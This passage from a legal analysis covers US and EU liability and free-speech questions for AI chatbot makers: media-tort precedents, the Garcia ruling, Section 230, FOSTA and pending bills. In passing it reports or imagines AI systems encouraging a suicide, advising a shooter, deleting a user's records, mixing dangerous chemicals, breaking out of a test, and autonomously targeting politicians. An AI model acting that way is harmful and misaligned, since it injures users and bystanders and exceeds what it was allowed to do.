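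The third judge, Edith Jones, agreed with the result only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims. Rubin's fallback reason for not upholding the verdict on a negligence theory was that the jury had made no findings on negligence and Hustler had not prepared a defence against it. *Herceg* is therefore somewhat weaker authority on negligence than on incitement. Hustler needed a trial and an appeal to win, although the article's text was never in dispute.

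The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and neighbouring states, reached a similar result in *James v. Meow Media* (2002). Michael Carneal, who was 14, shot and killed three students at his Kentucky high school. Their parents sued companies that made video games he had played, a film he had watched and websites he had visited. The court ruled for the companies mainly under state law. It held that they could not reasonably have foreseen that a customer would commit murder, that Carneal's crime was the legal cause of the deaths, and that the ideas and images in a game or film are not products. It treated the First Amendment as a further reason not to create a new duty.

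Some of these cases involved practical instructions, which are closer to a chatbot's advice than a violent story is. *Tort Liability for Media Speech*, a law review survey, includes one in which a child followed a television show's instructions to blow up a balloon containing a BB pellet. The balloon burst and blinded the child in one eye. In 1981, Georgia's highest court ruled for Walt Disney, which had made the show.

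Judges in these cases feared that a duty of care would discourage lawful speech. In a 1981 suit over an assault allegedly copied from a scene in a television film, a California court expected that liability would make networks more reluctant to choose controversial material. The fear is reasonable because a broadcaster cannot know which of its millions of viewers will react badly, so to be safe it would have to suit everything to the most fragile of them. A chatbot, by contrast, answers one person at a time and may have access to months of that person's messages, so it can adapt to a vulnerable user without changing what it tells everyone else.

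*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) shows that speakers can be liable for words that prompt people to act at once for the speaker's commercial gain. A radio station popular with teenagers announced where listeners could find a prize, and two of them raced there and caused a fatal accident. The California Supreme Court upheld an award against the station and rejected its free-speech defence with little discussion. Rubin distinguished the case because the broadcast was a promotion that carried no serious warning, while Hustler's article tried to dissuade its readers. A plaintiff could compare the station's promotion to an app that presses a child to keep chatting, though the comparison would not cover everything the chatbot says.

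### Incitement and help with a crime

The Supreme Court set the modern test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader over a speech that hinted at revenge on the government. A state may punish someone for urging others to break the law only if:

- the speaker directs the words to producing lawless action;
- the action is imminent;
- the words are likely to produce it.

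In a later case, the Court protected an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later". He had spoken to nobody in particular and, at worst, had called for illegal action at some indefinite time.

A chatbot's reply can come closer to incitement than a magazine article does. The Fifth Circuit doubted in *Herceg* that an article like Hustler's could ever qualify, since the theory grew out of concern about speakers rousing crowds. A chatbot replies immediately to one person, and Garcia alleged that a Character.AI chatbot answered her son moments before he killed himself. But the *Brandenburg* test also requires intent, and usually nobody at the company has seen the reply. Suicide is also not a crime in most of the country, so it may not count as lawless action, though the Fifth Circuit left open whether *Brandenburg* covers only crimes.

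Private words receive much less protection when the speaker intends the harm. In 2019 the highest court of Massachusetts rejected Michelle Carter's free-speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend over the phone to go through with his suicide. Carter knew what he was doing and wanted him to continue, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove the same about anyone at an AI company.

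Intent also decided *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. A man hired to commit murder followed much of its advice and killed three people in Maryland, one of them a disabled child. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. To get a ruling on the law before trial, Paladin had agreed that the court could assume the company intended to help criminals, and the result depended heavily on that concession. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury tested the assumption.

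Few publishers will make that concession again, so it remains unclear whether free speech protects accurate information that criminals may misuse. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, calls this a difficult and unresolved question. If courts allow liability only for people who distribute such material in order to promote crime, he expects AI companies to escape liability unless the employees responsible for the software had that purpose. If knowing distribution is enough, a company could be liable once it learns that its chatbot is giving out a particular dangerous recipe.

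### The argument that output is the developer's speech

People wrote everything at issue in *Herceg*, *James* and *Rice*. Before applying those cases to a chatbot, a court has to decide whether the chatbot's output is speech and, if it is, whose rights an award of damages would infringe. Those rights could be the developer's, for example, but not the chatbot's, because it has none. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, pointed out that no party in *Garcia* had claimed that the chatbot had rights.

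Developers choose the training data, rate sample answers, adjust the model and add filters. Volokh compares them to a newspaper owner who hires reporters and sets editorial policy without writing the articles. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) relies on *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a parade could not be forced to include a group whose message they did not want to convey. FIRE argues that a developer expresses something by selecting material and feedback for its model, as the organisers did by selecting marchers.

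The main opponent of this argument is Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who advises the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) contrasts a chatbot with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border guard for a totalitarian state. The game's designer built it to express a view about such states. The developer of a general chatbot wants it to be able to produce almost any statement, including ones the developer has never considered or would reject. As a test, Salib suggests asking a model for its favourite number, since nearly every possible answer would differ from the developer's own.

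He also argues that people do not write the rules a model uses to pick its words. The model acquires them in training, and nobody can read them well enough to predict its answer to a new question. He compares developers to parents, who influence what their children say without being the speakers. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett questioned whether decisions that a platform leaves to a language model express any human choice, and Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt.

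Salib's objection is strong for most individual sentences, such as the one recommending a poisonous mixture of cleaners, which reflects nobody's view. It is weak for deliberate policies. If a company trains its model to refuse to write racist jokes, the refusals reflect a view that people at the company hold.

### The argument that users have a right to receive it

Volokh thinks users' rights are a stronger basis for protection than the developer's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* reproduces the introduction to an article he wrote with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in which they say they are "inclined to say yes" to protecting AI output. They start from the standard reasons for free speech, which are self-government, the search for truth and open competition among ideas. All three depend on people being able to hear and read things as well as say them. Readers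 also have a protected interest in the words of speakers who have no rights of their own. For example, a ban on Aristotle's books would violate his readers' rights even though Aristotle, being dead, has none.

The Supreme Court has often recognised people's interest in receiving information. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom, in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a law requiring people to tell the post office if they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. He asks readers who dislike AI companies to imagine a hostile government deciding what a chatbot may tell them about immigration raids or slavery. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, similarly says that Florida obviously could not ban ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor.

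Users also have an interest as speakers, because they draft and edit with these programs. Courts have protected technology that people use to gather material for their own speech, such as cameras that record the police. A rule that severely limited these programs would burden what their users publish.

This argument is a good reason to bar the government from censoring a chatbot's politics, but it is a weaker defense for a company when a user is hurt. Goldman, who thinks chatbot output is plainly speech, was still uncomfortable celebrating the right to receive it when the listener was a child allegedly addicted to it. The victim who asked about stained tiles did not want a false answer about chemistry, so awarding damages for it would take away nothing the victim wanted, although it might make the company more cautious about answering other questions. How much more cautious would depend on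 the standard of care, so the listeners' interest is a better reason to limit liability than to rule it out.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

Salib concludes that AI outputs are not protected speech because nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through them. Developers and users do not express their own thoughts in the answers. Companies have speech rights only on behalf of the people in them, so a company cannot claim a right in words that none of those people said. Other scholars reach the same conclusion in other ways. Branum describes one theory that requires "speech certainty", meaning that speakers must know what they are saying while they say it. No human has that knowledge about a sentence a model is generating.

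Salib accepts that people have a protected interest under the First Amendment in hearing AI output and in using AI as a tool for their own speech, but he thinks courts should review laws affecting those interests less strictly. He is mainly concerned with safety legislation. If output were protected speech, a law barring chatbots from giving instructions for making a nerve agent might survive strict scrutiny, but a broader law that also covered less dangerous chemicals, to leave a margin for error, might not. The *Brandenburg* test would be even harder to meet, because it requires intent and a model can produce dangerous output without anyone intending it.

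FIRE objects that the government could control speech by regulating each step in making it. Courts have refused to separate writing from the finished book, and FIRE thinks they should treat prompting and training the same way. It also argues that if output is not speech, it cannot be defamatory, so people like Mark Walters would have no libel claim. This does not follow, because a state can define a false "statement" in libel law without deciding whether the Constitution protects it. If Salib is right, libel plaintiffs might even gain, because developers could lose the protection of rules that require plaintiffs to prove fault.

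Branum objects that if the law protects a person's words but not a machine's, someone has to tell them apart, and no existing tool can do that reliably for ordinary text. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate. Websites would probably check instead whether a real person controls each account, which would take away people's anonymity without showing who wrote what. This is a serious objection to using Salib's theory to regulate the whole internet. Branum recognises that it matters much less in an injury suit against a known chatbot company, because the court can examine the prompts and the product's design.

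Salib and Volokh both reject the idea that a chatbot has rights, think that users have a protected interest in its output, and accept some liability for harm. They disagree about how hard it should be for a company to invoke the users' interest. Salib's answer would be better for an injured person, because a court would weigh that interest against safety without requiring proof that someone at the company intended the harm.

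### What Judge Conway decided in *Garcia*

In its defence, Character Technologies argued that a victory for Garcia would restrict the public's right to receive speech. It also relied on earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons and Dragons, according to Courthouse News.

Conway ruled in May 2025 that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but found that the defendants had not shown that the chatbot's output was speech. They had compared it to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Conway wanted them to explain how a chatbot shares the features that make games expressive. In her view, they had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

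Conway found Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* "instructive", especially Barrett's doubt about an algorithm that simply gives users whatever it predicts they will like. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the output of such an algorithm than like a human editor's choices, so she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage. This left the question open, and the free-speech defence could not end the case before discovery.

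FIRE replied that stringing words together is exactly what speech is. It also noted that Barrett had written only for herself, about the moderation of other people's posts, and had said only that the answer "might" be different for some algorithms. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, added a more damaging point. Barrett was asking whether a platform makes editorial choices, but Conway had let the company assert a right belonging to its users, who still have an interest in hearing something even if no editor chose it.

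This criticism is right about Conway's reasoning. She accepted a listener's right but applied a test suited to a speaker's right. Bambauer noticed another inconsistency, since Conway elsewhere distinguishes defects in the app from "ideas or expressions within the app". But she approved of that distinction and thought it avoided the free-speech defence that media companies usually raise. Even if Conway had called the output speech, Garcia's complaints about missing age checks and reporting tools would have had a good chance of surviving.

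Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project helped to bring the suit, argues that words are not always speech, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* Three youth organisations supported Garcia with a brief by a University of Colorado law clinic. According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the brief argues that a model uses statistics to produce text, with no human purpose behind it. The brief compared this to copyright law, which protects only works that a human made. The comparison is imperfect because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also protects readers.

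The clinic's better argument was that the court needed facts before it could decide. *A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) develops a similar idea and lists factors a court could examine, such as how much of the training data people created and how far the user's prompts shaped the output. Mwafulirwa thinks the link between people and output is still intact for current chatbots. On that view, an evidentiary hearing would have favoured the company, but only after Garcia had seen the company's documents.

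FIRE urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal, which a federal judge may do when a debatable question of law controls the case. It warned that early rulings on new technology tend to last, and gave *Zeran* as an example. The case settled before any appeals court could consider the question, and because Conway was reluctant to decide it, other trial judges have little to follow.

### The free-speech dispute over the Florida State shooting

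Joshi's suit raises this question about a user who hurt other people. Reason quotes an NBC editor's post saying that ChatGPT had "advised" the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, about what would bring a mass shooting more media attention. The magazine objects to the word "advised" because it regards the answers as neutral information. Which description is right will matter under the First Amendment, since courts treat information about crime very differently from encouragement to commit it.

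OpenAI has raised the First Amendment and argued that it had no duty to warn anyone. Joshi responded in October that the company cannot use free speech to shield its conduct, Law360 reported. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

Joshi's emphasis on conduct is sensible, because a claim over the answers themselves would face all the obstacles in the media cases. *Brandenburg* requires words directed to producing a crime, and the court in *Rice* let the case proceed on the assumption that the publisher wanted to help criminals. Joshi would have trouble proving either about OpenAI. If the judge adopted Salib's theory, those tests would not apply, but Joshi would still have to establish a duty and causation under Florida law.

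Her claim that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone is different, because that duty would still let ChatGPT answer any question. Some states require therapists to act on a patient's threat, even though therapists work by talking. But the duty would depend on what users type, and people who knew that software might report them would become more careful about what they asked. Even a novelist planning a fictional murder has a free-speech interest in OpenAI's reporting rules, so a court would have reason to limit the duty to specific and serious threats.

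### Hosts, recommenders, chatbots and machines

The strength of a free-speech defence depends on what the software does with words, so each of the four kinds of defendant below can make a different argument.

| Defendant | The company's own free-speech interest | Other people's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Host that stores posts | Modest, mainly in choosing what to carry | Strong, because its users wrote the posts |
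| Platform that recommends posts | Strong where the ranking applies the company's own standards, disputed where it only predicts what users like | Strong, for both writers and readers |
| Maker of a chatbot | Strong for deliberate policies, weak for most single answers | Strong for readers, and for users who write with it |
| Maker of software that only acts | Usually none in the act itself | Usually none |

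A host's own free speech interest is modest, but the reasoning that protected booksellers in *Smith v. California* also protects a forum from strict liability for posts it has never read, even without Section 230. After *Moody*, a service that recommends content has a free speech claim of its own.

The program that runs the chemical dispenser is at the other end. Its code can be speech when an engineer publishes it for others to study, but releasing two chemicals into a bathroom communicates nothing. Salib cites the law professor Tim Wu, who argued before generative AI that the makers of search engines mostly want their software to do something, not to say something. Wu's distinction is disputed for search results, which people read, but it clearly fits the dispenser. A court could hold the dispenser's maker liable for a defective design without applying any special First Amendment test.

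An agent may do both kinds of work in a single task. To order two cleaners, it must send a message to a shop, but contract and product law have always regulated such messages without free-speech problems. Those problems do arise when the agent's job is to persuade. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines an inventor who tells a machine to bring down every politician who wants to regulate AI. The machine decides whom to target and what to say, then posts thousands of attack messages. The inventor chose only the political goal. A court could reasonably protect that choice, and readers' access to the messages, while allowing a rule that the messages disclose that they are automated.

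### Rules about function and rules about ideas

Most of the safeguards that plaintiffs want from chatbot companies regulate how the product works, but some would regulate what it may discuss. Age checks are the clearest example of the first kind. Eric Goldman wrote on his blog in May 2025 that the First Amendment categorically barred compulsory age checks online "until we hear otherwise", so an app could not be defective for lacking one. The next month, the Supreme Court partly answered the question in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before they can see sexual material that is obscene for minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because minors have no right to such material and the burden on adults was incidental.

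Goldman's categorical rule is no longer tenable, but *Paxton* does not settle whether a general chatbot can be required to check ages, because minors have a right to read most of its answers. Requiring age checks before sexual role-play would be close to the Texas law, but requiring them before any conversation would affect adults who want to ask about politics or illness without identifying themselves.

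Time limits also leave every idea available, as a library's closing time does, and a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a two-hour limit. A general duty to be less engaging raises more serious free speech concerns. In *Angelilli v. Activision* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois considered claims that Roblox, a game platform, had addicted children. The plaintiffs said the companies could have fixed the defects without changing any content. In a passage that FIRE quotes, the judge compared requiring such fixes to ordering authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers. The comparison is persuasive for a game's plot but less so for a notification sent at midnight, which a company can hold back without changing the story.

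A duty to cut off conversations about suicide depends on content, since the software has to recognise the subject. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, but the state's interest in keeping a child alive is as compelling as any. The company could meet a narrow duty by offering human help when a user appears to be in immediate danger. A ban on any discussion of suicide would also block conversations about grief, medicine and *Hamlet*, and would probably fail strict scrutiny.

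A rule that seems to regulate only how software works can still block ideas. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order keeping minors off ChatGPT would cut a 17-year-old off from its answers on every subject, even though it would not name any subject as forbidden. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down a much narrower restriction, California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

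A duty to give correct safety information fits neither category neatly. Checking whether a chatbot has met it requires reading the answer, but the duty doesn't suppress any opinion. The main precedent against it is the mushroom-guide case, *Winter*, because the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims partly for free-speech reasons. Volokh notes that the court left room for liability over fraudulent, intentional or malicious misrepresentation. He suggests that a company could be liable if it learns that its program is producing a specific falsehood and takes no reasonable steps to stop it. That would help a second person who received the advice about tiles, provided someone had reported the first case.

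## Why hosts are shielded and makers are not, and the laws that would change this

Under *Zeran*, a forum is not liable for leaving a poisonous cleaning tip online after a complaint, but a developer whose chatbot keeps giving out the same tip may have to compensate the next person the tip injures. The usual argument for shielding hosts has three premises: a host cannot review everything its users post, it gains so little from any one post that it will delete too much if a post can get it sued, and the injured person can still sue the author.

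### Testing the premises

A large platform can scan every upload with software, but neither the software nor a moderator can tell from a post whether a dentist really deals drugs. A volunteer on a small forum might read every post in an evening and still have no way to check the accusation. The claim about review therefore holds for both large platforms and small forums, if it means that hosts cannot easily find out which posts are false.

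An AI developer cannot read every answer its system gives, just as a forum cannot read every post. But the developer can test its system before release, which a forum cannot do with its members. A change to the model or its filters also affects every later answer, whereas deleting a post removes only that post.

Lawyers call over-removal by hosts collateral censorship. Suppose a forum earns a tenth of a cent from a post saying that a landlord ignored a gas leak, and the landlord complains. If one such complaint in a thousand leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend, leaving the post up costs the forum $50 on average. The forum will delete the post even if it is true and could save a tenant's life, because the benefit goes to readers. A large platform has the same incentive to delete each post but can survive a mistake, while a small forum might close after one lawsuit.

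Copyright claims give a rough idea of how hosts might act without Section 230, which does not cover them. Under a separate 1998 law, hosts risk losing their protection from these claims if they ignore a valid complaint. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million such complaints and found reasons to doubt the validity of nearly 30 percent. Some of the doubtful complaints may have been valid, and most of the complaints went to Google's search engine rather than to hosts, but a host that complied with all of them would have removed a lot of lawful material.

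The same calculation applies to an AI developer, which may earn a cent from an answer and lose millions over it. Critics of AI companies tend to overlook this. But while a forum that deletes a post costs the author an audience, and readers may never know, users notice when a chatbot refuses to answer. They can try a competitor, so a developer that refuses too often loses customers.

The right to sue the author often does victims little good. Zeran never found out who had posted the advertisements in his name, and other posters are abroad or have no money. The right is more useful on a small forum whose members know each other than on a platform with millions of throwaway accounts. When a chatbot makes up a harmful statement, there is usually no other author to sue unless the user asked for the harmful words. A full shield for developers would therefore leave many victims with nobody to sue,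 so the concern that liability would make developers too cautious is a better argument for a lenient standard of care than for a shield.

### What liability would do to useful answers

The economic case for making manufacturers pay goes back to Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a judge, who argued in the 1960s and 1970s that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. For a chatbot's bad advice, that is normally the developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every injury a defect causes, so it has a reason to look for precautions that courts would not have thought to require. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution, and victims bear the cost of all other injuries.

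The main objection to holding AI developers liable is that people can sue over a bad answer but not over a refusal. In an invented example, a chatbot answers a million questions a year about symptoms and earns two cents on each, or $20,000. Its answers lead 200 people to get treatment in time and mislead ten into waiting too long. If each outcome is worth $1 million, the answers do $190 million more good than harm. But if the company had to compensate all ten victims, it would owe $10 million and would stop answering. Under a rule that requires only reasonable safeguards, such as negligence or the risk-utility test, it could keep answering once it had them. It could also charge more for reliable medical answers, though probably not enough to capture most of the benefit.

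Liability would burden small projects most, because testing, insurance and legal advice cost about the same for ten thousand users as for ten million. Someone who releases a model's weights for free also has no income from it, no logs of what it told people and no way to fix the copies on other people's computers. But people harmed by a free model are hurt just as badly. The law could instead hold liable the businesses that build paid services on free models, since they have revenue and can add filters.

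The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, predicted in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* that removing Section 230 protection from AI "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts". Since then, companies have kept offering chatbots to the public, although no American court has ruled that Section 230 protects the answers. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because no injury suit against a chatbot's maker appears to have reached a verdict.

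### What happened after Congress narrowed the shield in 2018

Congress has cut back Section 230 for hosts once, in the 2018 Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law added an exception for sex trafficking and made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

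Hosts reacted to FOSTA before anyone had charged them. Craigslist closed its American personal ads in March 2018, before the president had signed the law, and said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Most of those ads were from people lawfully looking for a date. Reddit banned several forums about sex work the same week. The theory of collateral censorship predicts that hosts will close a whole section because some of it might be illegal.

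The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new criminal offence, partly because older laws were already working. The government had used those laws to seize Backpage, the best-known site for sex advertisements, five days before FOSTA took effect. The auditors also reported that sites had since moved abroad, which made it harder to gather evidence.

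Courts then read the law narrowly. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), a case about sexual images of children, the Ninth Circuit held that victims can use the exception only if the site's own conduct amounted to the federal crime of sex trafficking. Profiting from a site while knowing in general that users post such material was not enough. In 2023, five years after Craigslist's personal ads disappeared, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the new crime after reading "promote or facilitate" to mean aiding and abetting. But the same year the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, let a trafficking victim sue a supplier, Salesforce, for selling Backpage the software and advice that helped it grow.

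The evidence on how FOSTA affected safety is thin. In *Erased* (2020), a survey of sex workers by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, nearly three quarters of online respondents said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. But fewer than 100 people answered online, they chose to take part, and nobody can separate the law's effect from that of Backpage's closure the same month. There is also no reliable count of trafficking victims from before and after the law, so its benefits are unproven too. An AI developer facing suits over medical advice might stop offering it, as Craigslist stopped running personal ads.

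### Bills in Congress

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Removes the defence from claims that involve generative AI | Lapsed after a senator blocked it |
| Sunset Section 230 Act (2025) | Repeals Section 230 after two years | In a Senate committee |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Creates a federal claim against AI developers | In a Senate committee |
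| White House framework (2026) | Asks Congress to limit what states can do to developers | Not binding |
| California's AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Makes software subject to liability without fault | Covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026 |

The *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act*, a 2023 Senate bill by Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would have added another exception to subsection (e). A company could not have used Section 230 as a defense if the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by its service. Companies would have kept their protection for removing material in good faith. As with the existing exceptions, plaintiffs would still have had to prove their case.

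For a chatbot's own answers, the exception would have confirmed what most courts would probably decide anyway. It would have affected hosts more, because "involves" is a broad word. If a forum used a model to translate a member's libellous post accurately, the libel would still be the member's, but the claim would arguably involve the forum's use of AI, and the forum could lose its protection. TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* describes a coalition letter against the bill, whose signers included the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF. R Street's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* gives examples such as a person editing an essay with ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but an exception limited to cases where the model's own contribution makes the material unlawful would meet it.

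Senator Josh Hawley's office announced that he had asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote and that an objection had blocked it. A witness has since urged the Senate Commerce Committee to support a newer bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that would have the same effect. The witness thought Section 230 already excludes AI output but feared that lower courts would stretch the statute to cover it, as they had stretched the statute after *Zeran*.

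Repealing Section 230 would go much further for hosts and change little for chatbots. Five senators from each party introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* in the U.S. Senate in December 2025. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin said it would let people harmed online take companies to court. They would still need a valid claim, and hosts would keep their First Amendment defence. But forums would again face the choice that followed the CompuServe and Prodigy rulings. The Washington Times (2026) reported experts' warnings that platforms would either remove too much or stop moderating. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* suggests that platforms might also rely less on ranking posts by engagement, which many supporters of repeal want. A House bill by Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, would end Section 230 at the end of December 2026, now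 weeks away, according to The Epoch Times' *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier*. The bill went to committee.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Durbin and Hawley, deals with makers instead. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car whose maker parents can sue, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The bill would let individuals, classes of plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the federal government sue the developer of an AI system in federal court on any of four grounds:

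- careless design;
- careless instructions or warnings;
- a broken express promise about the product;
- a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

A plaintiff who alleged a careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill attaches that requirement only to this first ground, so a plaintiff who alleged a defective condition instead might avoid it. Developers would contest that reading, because it would make proof of a safer design optional.

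Several other terms of the bill would affect cases like those against OpenAI. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so a self-employed person whose records an agent deleted could sue despite the economic loss rule. People defamed by a chatbot could also sue, although *Gertz* would still require them to prove fault. A company apparently could not sue, because the bill gives private claims only to individuals and classes of individuals. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' right to sue or unreasonably limit liability. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The bill would also cover injuries that happened before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterwards.

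The bill has no exemption for free or open-source software. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who codes an AI system for other people's use, even if they earn nothing. Its definition of an AI system is wide enough to cover a recommendation algorithm. But the bill does not mention Section 230, so a platform sued over its feed would presumably still raise that defence.

PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists the bill's status as introduced. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and Durbin, who sponsored both this one and the repeal, is retiring that month. A different Hawley-Durbin bill has a better chance. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the bill is part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill and would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that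 intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Recklessness would be easier to prove than what the Ninth Circuit required in the Reddit case. The two senators have also proposed barring platforms from sending cases about harm to minors to private arbitration. The law professor Myriam Gilles told a Senate panel that new rights to sue do victims no good if companies can move the cases into arbitration.

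In the autumn of 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Current hacking law requires intentional access, so it is hard to apply when an agent breaks out of a test. In October, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

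### How federal law overrides state law

Subsection (e)(3) overrides only state laws that are inconsistent with Section 230. Courts apply it claim by claim, to new statutes as well as old libel rules. If a state law required forums to delete poisonous cleaning tips within a day of a complaint, a court following *Zeran* would refuse to enforce it. States can still regulate a company's own product.

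California used that freedom in AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The maker of the agent that ordered two cleaners and released them together could not argue in court that the agent had acted on its own.

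The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the mixture, that the dispenser's maker was partly to blame, or that the agent did not cause the injury. The statute preserves other defences, which would include Section 230 where it applies. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow. It may be even narrower in practice, because a lawyer can often reframe the argument that the AI acted unpredictably as an argument that its act was unforeseeable. The statute is mainly useful for stopping a company from treating its software as a separate wrongdoer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and lists the technology group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

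Congress could override laws like this one. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and stop states from penalising developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. The recommendations are not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

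Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares this proposal, which concerns other people's conduct, with Section 230, which concerns other people's content. The proposal would not affect the person who asked a chatbot about stained tiles, because no third party broke the law. It would probably not affect the Raines' suit either, since suicide is generally not a crime. It might affect Vandana Joshi's suit, which blames OpenAI for a shooting. A court would have to decide whether damages for negligence "penalise" a developer, and whether negligence is one of the general laws that states would keep. The argument that the victim can sue the wrongdoer instead is no stronger here than it was for anonymous posts, since a gunman in prison rarely has money.

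In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) expects a specific duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have crisis-prevention protocols, to survive a legal challenge. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapting safeguards would be easier to attack as punishment for what users do, so Tran thinks states might stop writing such laws even before a judge rules on the question. That is a real risk if Congress copies the framework's wording, which does not define where design ends and a third party's conduct begins.

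Republicans disagree among themselves. A draft bill by Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee mostly followed the White House's priorities but differed on developers' liability and proposed to repeal Section 230, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would make AI companies responsible for designing safe products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). That bill would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether injured people would gain from replacing state laws with a federal duty would depend on whether they could sue under that duty themselves.

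### The European Union's rule for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) classifies software as a product, a question that American judges decide case by case. It requires member states to make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even without proof of carelessness. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

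The rule covers software that runs on a remote server as well as software on a device. But information is not a product, according to an explanatory paragraph reproduced by Lexaris. The EU's highest court had already held in *Krone* (2021), a case much like the American one about the mushroom guide, that wrong advice does not make a newspaper defective. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software delivering information, and the directive does not specify whether it would be treated as software or as information.

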